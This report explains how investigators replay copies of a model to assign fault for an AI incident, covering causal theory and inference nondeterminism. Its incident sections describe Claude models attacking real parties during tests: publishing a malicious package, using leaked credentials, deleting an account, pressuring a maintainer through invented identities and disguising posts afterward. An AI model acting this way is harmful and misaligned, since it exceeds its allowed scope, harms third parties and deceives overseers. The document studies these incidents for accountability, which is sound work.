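# Attributing Fault for a Single AI Incident by Replaying Copies of the Model

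## The incident, the copies and the three candidates for fault

Replay is a method of investigating harm by an AI agent, a language model that acts on computer systems through software tools. Investigators take the record of what the agent did, start copies of the same model from some point in that record, and watch what the copies do. They can leave the record unchanged or change one thing in it. The aim is to explain a single incident, an event in which an AI system's action caused or could have caused harm, and to determine whether the fault lay with the model, the material it was working from, or the people who deployed it.

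Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the method on real incidents in 2026, as did the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In both cases, Claude models had attacked real people or companies during security tests.

### How an agent runs

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training and which stay fixed while the model is in use. The model takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

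The probabilities of single tokens fix the probabilities of whole actions. If a command has three tokens, and the model gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn, the command comes out with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Agents complicate this a little because they usually write out some reasoning, a chain of thought, before they act, and the reasoning is itself a random draw. Write c for the text the model has before it, r for a stretch of reasoning and a for an action. Then

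π(a | c) = Σ P(r | c) × P(a | c, r),

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model could have written. The function π is the model's policy, the mapping from a situation to probabilities over next actions. One unlikely sentence in the reasoning can make a normally improbable action probable, so an investigator cannot read the odds of an act off the single run in which it happened.

The scaffolding is ordinary code that passes text to and from the model and connects it to its tools. When the model writes a tool call, such as a command to run or a request to fetch a web page, the scaffolding executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model reasons again. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment: the instructions, any documents, the tool results and its own earlier output. The transcript is the recorded sequence of all this. In the incidents that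 Anthropic assessed in September 2026, each run repeated this cycle for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human turn, and the longest transcripts contained around two thousand actions.

Runs like these exceed the maximum context length. The usual remedy is compaction: when the context is nearly full, the system replaces the long transcript with a summary of the work so far, and the run continues from the summary. Anthropic marks two compactions in one transcript of 1,881 actions, at about actions 870 and 1,690. After each one, the copy worked from the summary, and any omissions or errors in it persisted for the rest of the run. Compaction matters for fault, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that compaction messages played a part in the AISI incident.

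### One policy, many copies

Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same weights. The provider loads them onto many machines, and each running instance is a copy. Thousands of copies may run at once on unrelated tasks. They all share one policy but differ in their contexts and random draws. Running a copy does not change its weights, so whatever it has "learned" during a run is stored in its context as plain text.

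An investigator can therefore recreate the conditions under which the model acted, which is impossible with a person. A human suspect who returns to the scene remembers the first occasion, knows that people are watching, and has aged. A fresh copy of the model, given the old transcript as its context, has the same weights and the same preceding text as the copy that did the harm, so the two match in the respects that determine the next action. Running the fresh copy from that point with new random draws is a rerun, which Anthropic calls resampling. If the investigator first changes one thing in the context, it is an edited rerun.

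A copy can start from the same point as the original only if the developer kept the exact version of the weights and the transcript is complete, including the hidden reasoning and compaction summaries. The outside world is harder to restore. Letting the copies act against the same victims again would be irresponsible, so in longer reruns Anthropic had another Claude model invent the tool results. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted copies from an edited compaction summary and likewise used a simulator with no internet connection. From the first invented tool result onward, the copy's situation only resembles the original.

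Chance also affects the outcome. An incident and a rerun are separate samples from the model's policy, so they may differ. Sometimes the original outcome was a rare one, and Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was true of one model's decision to stop its attack.

### Four incidents

Three of the incidents come from Anthropic's September assessment, which revised the company's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Anthropic developed the models, wrote the prompts and ran the tests, so it was both the developer and, in large part, the operator, the party that deploys a model and chooses its instructions, permissions, tools and safeguards. An outside firm, Irregular,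 built the environments.

Anthropic told the models in the prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, the environments were connected to the open internet because of a misconfiguration, which followed what Anthropic describes as a misunderstanding between the two firms. Neither firm noticed. The prompts did not list which systems were in or out of bounds. Anthropic had switched off the filters that guard its public products against misuse, as is common in such tests, but the models had been through their normal safety training.

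*Mythos 5 and the malicious package.* Claude Mythos 5 read in a document inside the exercise that a simulated employee would regularly install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model spent most of a very long run obtaining a PyPI account, then published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that routinely scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated and never seriously reconsidered that conclusion.

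An internal Anthropic research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was partway through its task when the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and reached the public internet. It ran a series of tests to find out whether this internet was real, concluded that it was a sealed replica, and assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It tried to enter several of them and got into one, which belonged to an unrelated third party. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

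Irregular had given the fictional target a name that a real company's website also used. Claude Opus 4.7 did not find the flag where it was supposed to be, so it searched more widely and found the real company. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name matched. It then downloaded user records, deleted a user account, and ended its attack when the company's server stopped responding. Four runs attacked the same company. They may not have been fully independent, because the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there.

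In the fourth incident, unlike the others, AISI was the operator and Anthropic was only the developer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records the same roles, and lists OpenAI as a second developer because one of its models took two of the unsanctioned actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing several models on simulated networks between 25 and 28 July 2026. It had deliberately disabled the developers' filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to stay away from real people and systems. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the model to believe, falsely, that no solution existed within the intended bounds.

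In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted an open-source software project unrelated to the task. It submitted malicious code and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Once someone objected, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the test system and shut everything down within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

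Anthropic's assessment covers one more case, which Anthropic has studied in less depth. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task but could not because of an error in Anthropic's test software, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

### Model, context and operator

At each step of a run, the copy draws an action from π(a | c), the world returns a result, and the result becomes part of the next c. The three candidates for fault can be defined fairly precisely in these terms. Blaming the model means judging that π was bad, because a sound model given the same context would have been much less likely to act as this one did. Blaming the context means judging that c was misleading, so that a sound model might well have done the same. Blaming the operator means faulting someone's choices about what went into c, what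 the agent could access, and who was watching.

Context and operator overlap and are easy to confuse. Anthropic's statement to its models that they had no internet access was both an operator's choice and part of the context. The open network connection was also on the operator's side, but it was not in the context until the model came across it. Other parts of the context did not come from an operator, such as PyPI's replies to Mythos 5 and the web pages of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked.

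The model's own earlier output can count as either part of the situation or the model's behaviour, depending on where a rerun starts. Once Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, that remark became context for everything after it. The remark counts as part of the situation if an investigator starts the rerun late in the transcript, but as something the model did if the rerun starts at the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when it warns that copies may misbehave in reruns partly because they are continuing misbehaviour already in the transcript.

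*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes differently, into system factors (training, standing instructions and scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors, which are the lapses in the agent's understanding or decisions that immediately precede the harm. The paper acknowledges that the line between system and contextual factors can be unclear, and advises analysts to put a factor in whichever category best suggests a remedy. That is sensible for preventing incidents but less useful for assigning fault, because a developer may have written one standing instruction and an operator another, and the scheme puts both under "system".

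A fourth candidate is the software and hardware that serve the model. The model's outputs depend on this system as well as on the weights, because it loads the weights onto chips, processes many users' requests together, does the arithmetic with rounded numbers and makes the random draw. Rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, so the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, which is called nondeterminism. The differences are usually tiny. But a faulty chip, a bug in the code that draws tokens, or the wrong version of the weights could lead to an act that the policy, correctly computed, would almost never produce. Copies on a working machine would then behave well, and the investigator might attribute the incident to bad luck. Neither Anthropic's assessment nor AISI's incident report names such a defect as a cause, but a replay that does not check for one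 overlooks a possible cause.

### Three questions in one word

"Fault" covers three questions: what caused the act, who broke a duty, and who should pay. Replay bears most directly on causation. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, the misconfiguration is a but-for cause, a factor without which the incident would not have happened, though not necessarily the only one. Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause and says that it exposed a second failure, in the model. This is a change from July, when Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's disposition to act as its makers intend. The network was equally open in both accounts, but between them Anthropic had studied the model's conduct more closely, partly through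 reruns.

Reruns cannot settle questions of duty by themselves, because duty concerns what someone ought to have done. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. By that standard, an operator who leaves the network open has failed even if the model was badly trained. Anthropic says that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail, which puts a duty on the developer even if the operator was careless, and both duties can apply to the same incident.

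What the operator could have foreseen also matters. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the AISI attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. AISI says it did not anticipate their extent or severity. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. That admission is better evidence about AISI's duty than any rerun could be, because the duty depends on what AISI should have expected of the model, and a rerun shows what the model tends to do.

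Laboratory tests are even less able to settle who should pay. A model owns nothing, so if it is found at fault, the developer or someone else with money has to pay. For Mythos 5, a finding against the model leads back to Anthropic's choice between two versions it had trained, one with early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. Anthropic released the version without them because its staff found it more usable. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

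In Anthropic's own three incidents, shifting blame from operator to developer mostly keeps it within one company. The main question between separate parties is how much blame Irregular bears. In the AISI case, the same shift would move blame from a public body to a private firm. Anthropic and AISI were each investigating an incident in which they had a stake, and both have asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, for a review. When Anthropic said in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", it was committing to repair, in the tradition of engineering reviews that avoid assigning blame. It was not admitting that it alone caused the harm, and the statement leaves open what Anthropic or Irregular might owe the companies whose systems the models entered.

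## What it takes to say that one factor caused one incident

Suppose investigators delete one sentence from an agent's instructions, rerun a hundred copies, and find that fewer of them attack. They then know that the sentence makes an attack more likely, but not yet that it caused the attack under investigation. Some copies attack even without the sentence, so the original might have too.

Courts face the same gap in lawsuits over drugs. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a 2014 case in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to prove general causation, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it had caused theirs. The court found no proof of general causation at doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams and left the question open at 80. It found no proof of specific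 causation in the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

### General and single-case causation

The statisticians Dawid and Musio call the general problem "effects of causes" and the single-case problem "causes of effects". The single-case problem is peculiar because the events are known and only the relation between them is uncertain. In their example, a patient named Juanita took 80 milligrams of Lipitor a day for three years and developed diabetes. No further examination of Juanita would reveal whether the drug caused her diabetes. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, had already argued that blame in legal cases depends on causes of effects, and that researchers underestimate how hard these are to model.

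An AI incident has the same form. The transcript shows that Anthropic told Mythos 5 it had no internet access, and that Mythos 5 published a malicious package. It does not show whether the model would have published the package if Anthropic had not told it this.

The general and single-case answers can differ widely even in a simple system. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a program trained to play the video game Pong in a version where the screen sometimes went black. In one run its score fell from 21 to 15. Blackouts are bad for a player that works from the screen, but 13 of the 15 in that run made no difference. The other two, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the lost points, which came more than 50 steps later.

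The researchers found the two harmful steps by replaying the game with normal play restored at some steps and the recorded events kept at the others. They split the run of about 1,750 steps in half, discarded any part where restoring normal play did not change the score, and kept splitting what was left for about 11 rounds. The search works if the harmful steps are few and do not cancel each other out. It also needs a simulator that can continue the game from any step, and investigators of an attack on a real company do not have one.

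Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The lowest is association, P(y | x), which here is the share of recorded runs with the sentence in their prompts that ended in an attack. The next is intervention, P(y | do(x)), the share of runs that would end in an attack if someone put the sentence in. The two can differ if, for example, operators use the sentence mainly in security tests, where agents attack more often anyway. The records would then make a harmless sentence look dangerous. An investigator avoids this problem by deciding which copies get the sentence.

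The top level is the counterfactual, which here means whether this run, which had the sentence and ended in an attack, would have ended in one without the sentence. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that data from one level almost always leave questions at a higher level open, however much data there are.

Pearl illustrates the barrier with patients who have taken a drug: nobody can go back and treat the same patients without it. Investigators can do roughly that with a model, but ordinary reruns stop one level below the top of the ladder. Each rerun takes fresh random draws, so together they measure how often the policy attacks in the edited context, which is the result of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues allow an exception for someone who knows the mechanism and can compute the counterfactual from it.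 A developer has the weights and the code that draws the tokens, so it could in principle repeat a run with the original random draws held fixed.

### The but-for test and where it fails

Lawyers usually handle a single case with a but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the factor. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes it, one event depends on an earlier one if the later event is also missing from the possible world most like ours in which the earlier one is missing. Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before the change and lets events unfold from there. An edited rerun works in much the same way, with the transcript as the past.

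The test gives an answer only once someone specifies what would have replaced the factor. Dawid and Musio point out that one can ask whether Juanita became ill because she took 80 milligrams rather than 40, or because she took the drug for three years rather than two, and each question requires a different comparison. For Mythos 5, an investigator could delete the statement that there was no internet access, correct it, or add a list of permitted systems, and these changes might well produce different results. The results might also depend on whether the investigator defines the outcome as "published this package" or "attacked any outside system", since a copy could attack an outside system without publishing this package.

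The investigator also has to decide what stays the same in the imagined world. Dawid and Musio call this "a matter of imagination rather than science", and give the example of the American states that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. If the companies had published what they knew, people would have smoked less and lived longer, and their longer lives might have cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if one imagines people who are healthier but die at the same age. Editing a transcript raises a similar difficulty. If the investigator deletes the statement about internet access but leaves in the model's later remark that its surroundings are simulated, the statement may still influence the run through that remark.

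Even a well-specified but-for test gives the wrong answer when the harm is overdetermined, meaning that more than one factor was enough to cause it. Suppose an agent deletes customer records that the company needed. Its instructions and a file it read both told it to delete old records, and either would have been enough. If an investigator removes only the instruction or only the file, the agent still deletes the records, so the test finds that neither was a cause.

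Pre-emption differs in that one of the potential causes never takes effect. Suppose two copies of a model are working on the same database. One deletes a table, and a second later the other sends the same command and gets an error because the table is gone. Without the first copy's command, the second copy would have deleted the table, so under the test the first copy did not cause the loss, even though it deleted the table. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's reaches it first.

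### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause to handle such cases. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that give each variable's value from the others. In the version set out by Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

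1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the factor, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

If the set in the second condition is empty, the condition is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

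In the database example, the variables are whether each copy sent the command and whether each copy's command removed the table. The second copy's command did not remove it. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the first copy's command, the table survives, so the first copy's command is a cause. Taking away the second copy's command never saves the table, whatever we hold fixed, so that command is not a cause.

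The result is different for the customer records, where only removing both the instruction and the file prevents the deletion. Holding the file at its actual value does not help to show that the instruction mattered, because the file was there. Halpern's definition therefore makes the pair the cause and each text "part of a cause". The versions that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 let the analyst set other variables to values they never had, such as a missing file, so they counted each text as a cause by itself.

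These verdicts depend on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern shows this with a forest that burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start the fire. If the analyst includes variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If the analyst adds variables for whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both, each becomes a full cause. If the only addition is a variable for a fire from the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern considers this a virtue, because the choice of variables expresses what we care about. It is less helpful in a dispute between a developer and an operator, who care about different things and would choose different variables for the same incident.

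Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but it also notes dozens of attempts to improve on Pearl's account and adds one of its own.

Many causes that nobody would blame also pass all these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a gardener who fails to water someone's flowers, which die. The flowers would have lived if the Queen had watered them, so her failure passes the but-for test too. Some philosophers respond that a cause must depart from what is normal or expected. Lewis held that both failures are causes and that we mention only the relevant one. In the Mythos 5 incident, nobody would have installed the package if PyPI had refused to open new accounts or if security vendors had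 not scanned new packages. Singling out the open network as *the* cause requires a view of what the operator was supposed to do.

### The probability of necessity

In the Halpern-Pearl equations, the factors fix the outcome, whereas an agent's actions also depend on chance. Lewis allowed for chance by saying that an event depends on a factor if the event would have been much less likely without it. Edited reruns can measure this change in probability. But if removing a factor lowers the chance of an attack from 60% to 15%, some attacks would still have happened without it, and someone assigning fault wants to know how likely it is that this incident was one of them.

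The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the incident would not have happened without the factor, given that the factor was present and the incident did happen. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, worked out what experiments can reveal about it. Let p₁ be the recurrence rate, the share of reruns in which the harmful act happens again, when the factor is present, and p₀ the rate when it is absent. Then

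max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

To see how the formula works, suppose we could use each of 100 equally likely sequences of random draws twice, once with the factor and once without it. At recurrence rates of 60% and 15%, 60 sequences lead to an attack with the factor and 15 lead to one without it. If all 15 are among the 60, the other 45 attacks depended on the factor, and PN is 45/60 = 0.75. If none of the 15 are among the 60, all 60 attacks depended on it, and PN is 1. PN must therefore be between 0.75 and 1, so it is more likely than not that the factor was necessary.

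Now suppose the attack rate is 60% with the factor and 40% without it. If the 40 sequences that lead to an attack without the factor are all among the 60 that lead to one with it, only 20 attacks depended on the factor, and PN is 20/60, or about 0.33. If the 40 are exactly the sequences that were harmless with the factor, all 60 attacks depended on it, and PN is again 1. PN could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1, so an investigator cannot tell whether the factor was more likely than not a cause of this incident, although it clearly raises the rate.

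More reruns would not narrow either range, because the calculation already assumes that we know both rates exactly. We would also need to know how far the two groups of sequences overlap, which ordinary reruns do not reveal because they never use the same draws both with and without the factor. Dawid and Musio derive the same bounds and warn against a common misreading. PN must exceed one half if the factor more than doubles the rate, a rule that some courts have used, but PN may still exceed one half if the factor less than doubles the rate.

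The range narrows when the incident recurs very reliably. The upper bound falls below 1 once p₁ and p₀ sum to more than 1, because the two groups must then overlap. With rates of 90% and 40%, PN lies between 0.56 and 0.67. If every rerun with the factor ends in the incident, the two bounds are equal and PN is exactly 1 − p₀.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

PN equals its lower bound if the factor never prevents an incident, an assumption called monotonicity. In the count above, every sequence that leads to an attack without the factor would then also lead to one with it, so the overlap is as large as possible and PN is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. This gives 0.75 and 0.33 for the two examples.

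Monotonicity is a strong assumption for text in a prompt, because the same words can have opposite effects in different runs. Telling an agent that it has no internet access might lead one copy to dismiss a real website as part of the simulation, but might stop another from looking for websites at all. If the recurrence rate is higher without the factor than with it, monotonicity is false. But a lower rate without the factor does not prove monotonicity true, because the factor could have prevented a few attacks while causing many more.

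The bounds also assume exogeneity, meaning that nothing influences both whether the factor is present and how the case would turn out. Tian and Pearl show why this matters with an invented lawsuit over a patient who died after taking a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug die, against 14 of 1,000 people not given it. These rates give a lower bound on PN of only 0.125. But outside the trial, where half the patients choose the drug, 2 of every 1,000 takers die and 28 of every 1,000 non-takers. The deaths among non-takers come to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. Everyone who would have died without the drug was therefore a non-taker, so the drug must have killed the takers who died, and PN is 1.

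Unlike the people in the trial, the patient in the lawsuit had chosen the drug, so the trial's results may not apply to that patient. A study of how agents respond to a prompt across many ordinary tasks has the same weakness when used as evidence about one incident. Rerunning the model from a point in the incident's own transcript largely avoids this weakness, because every copy has the same earlier text and the investigator decides which copies get the factor. The weakness returns if the investigator reruns from the beginning and sorts the results by whether the model happened to write a certain remark. This shows only an association, because whatever led the model to write the remark may also have led it to attack.

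Matching the circumstances of the incident can greatly change the bounds on PN. Suppose tests on many tasks give the rates from the second example, 60% with the factor and 40% without it, but half the tasks are impossible. The rates are 90% and 30% on the impossible tasks, and 30% and 50% on the possible ones. If the incident happened during an impossible task, only the rates for impossible tasks are relevant, and PN lies between 0.67 and 0.78 instead of between 0.33 and 1. On the possible tasks the factor lowers the rate, so monotonicity cannot hold there.

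Knowing the steps between the factor and the act can also narrow the bounds. Dawid and Musio report that if the factor works entirely through one intermediate event, data on that event can reduce the upper bound but not raise the lower one. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from the Tian-Pearl bounds and tightens them with partial knowledge of how the variables affect each other.

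To isolate a factor's effect on one incident, the random draws have to be the same in the actual and the imagined world. Dawid and Musio describe a model of causation in which chance operates independently in the two worlds. If the context is the same apart from the factor, their model gives a single value for PN, 1 − p₀, which is 0.85 and 0.60 in the two examples. But the formula also gives 0.85 for a factor that has no effect, with a rate of 15% both with and without it. This is because a new set of draws would probably not have produced the attack anyway, so the formula counts a difference due only to luck as an effect of the factor.

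For a model, "the same luck" can mean the same list of random numbers, while for people it is only a philosopher's device. Pearl handles single cases with equations in which the outcome follows exactly from the factor and some background conditions. Dawid objects that for a patient such conditions are hard even to conceive of. For a language model, they are mostly ordinary data (the weights, the context and the random draws). Dawid's objection still applies to everything outside the model, such as what a website would have returned to a request that nobody sent.

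### Why copies cannot vary the model

So far, the factor has been something in the context. Copies work well for testing such factors because they keep the policy constant while the investigator changes the text. For the same reason, they cannot test whether the model was the cause. If 60% of the copies repeat the attack, that rate is p₁, and running more copies cannot measure p₀.

A high recurrence rate does not prove that the model was at fault, because it is equally compatible with a context in which almost any model would have attacked. Even a model that attacks real companies in only 2% of such situations may be much worse than the alternatives.

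The claim that the model caused the incident can be tested only against a named comparator, a different model put in the same position. If p₀ is instead set by removing the model altogether, there is no agent and therefore no attack, so p₀ is 0 and PN is 1. PN would be 1 for everything the agent ever did, good or bad, so it would not help determine fault.

The answer then depends on the comparator. Suppose the model under investigation repeats its attack in 60% of reruns. If the comparator attacks in 5%, the probability that the choice of model was necessary for the incident is at least 0.92. If the comparator attacks in 55%, that probability is between 0.08 and 0.75. Comparing the released Mythos 5 with the version that had the boundary exercises would test whether Anthropic's choice between them made the difference, but not whether Mythos 5 behaved worse than other companies' models.

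## Exact replay and the limits set by nondeterminism

The bounds on the probability of necessity are often wide because ordinary reruns don't reuse the random draws of the original run. An exact replay gives the same model the same inputs and the same draws, so it should produce the same tokens. An investigator could then change one sentence in the context, keep the draws, and see how the original run would have gone with that change.

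The first step, replaying the incident exactly, is difficult because the same model can write different text from the same input, even with all deliberate randomness turned off.

### Why the same input gives different output

Some of the variation is intentional. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the software makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the logit and T is a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. At other temperatures it draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers.

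Recording the seed is not always enough, because servers process requests in batches and the replayed request must receive the same random numbers as before. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solved this by tying the random number generator to the request instead of its place in the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Seeded outputs changed in all 20 test cases where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

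The unintended variation starts with rounding errors, which depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test that summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different results.

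In ordinary language-model serving, the order of additions changes mainly because the batch size changes. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a kernel with only one row of numbers to add splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, there is enough work to give each processor whole rows, so the kernel adds each row from left to right. A common explanation is that the many processors on a graphics chip (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this does not cause the changes in ordinary serving. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

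One user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, though not normally on what they write. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied the neighbouring requests in a batch and found that changing their number could change the results but changing their wording never did.

The serving software can also process the same text in two ways, because it processes a prompt many tokens at a time but generates an answer one token at a time. This affects any replay that starts in the middle of a transcript, because the original copy generated the transcript token by token and the fresh copy processes it in bulk. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods at 384 positions using vLLM, another popular serving program. At default settings, the logits matched exactly at 53 positions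 for Llama 3.1 8B and at only 5 for Gemma 3 4B, both small models.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, which adds a further complication. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A tiny rounding difference in the router can send a token to a different expert, and the model then does a different calculation. Zhao and colleagues ran a system that generates tokens quickly, checks them against a fixed reference calculation, and discards tokens when the two disagree. It discarded 45% of the tokens from a mixture-of-experts model but 24% from a model of similar size without experts, and they offer changes in routing as a plausible explanation. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert can take from each batch. Qin and colleagues point out that other users' tokens can directly affect the calculation in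 these designs.

Different types of chip also round differently. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four problem sets with greedy decoding, using three types of Nvidia GPU. For 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and problem set, at least two of the GPUs produced different text. A replay does not need the original machine, though, since Cankaya found that separate cards of the same product gave identical results.

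Cooper and colleagues also found that a changed date in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. The standard template for one of their models inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different text. This alone caused up to 38% of the prompts to diverge. Anyone replaying an incident weeks later could also mistake the effect of a new date for a hardware effect.

### How one token changes a whole run

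Most rounding differences don't change the output, because the same token still has the highest score. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 saying Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City". The full answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

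Once two texts differ, they keep diverging because each new token becomes part of the context for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one at a time and then with the server handling several at once. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

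Long runs are especially likely to diverge when replayed. If each token independently has a probability p of changing, a run of L tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is one in a million, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.1% chance of diverging. A run of 2,000 actions, like the longest in Anthropic's September assessment, would have a million tokens if each action took 500, including the reasoning, and would have a 63% chance of diverging.

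Greater numerical precision reduces p but does not bring it to zero. Cooper and colleagues found near-ties of every size, so making the rounding errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer. If a changed token is part of a command, the agent may open a different file or visit a different website, and the two runs then differ in what they have seen as well as what they have written.

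In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences matter. They tested four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In one set of tests, a small reasoning model attempted 500 mathematics problems. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its answers diverged on over 90% of them. The more precise 32-bit format, FP32, reduced this to 2.2% but doubles the memory and time required.

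The same model's accuracy on a harder mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations. That test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. The model's answers also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem.

A model's wording can change between runs without changing the outcome. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Those answers were short, so a 30-hour agent run may not be as stable.

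Averages are much steadier than single runs. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across configurations. Rounding therefore makes it hard to repeat a single run but has little effect on estimates of how often a model does something, which is what reruns with fresh draws are meant to measure.

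### Deterministic serving in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with an improved kernel. SGLang and vLLM have since added batch-invariant modes, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on the Thinking Machines kernels.

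These modes can slow a busy server considerably. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured output losses of up to 74%. Their alternative kept the fast kernels and padded the batches to a constant size while the model generated text, which raised output by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant mode.

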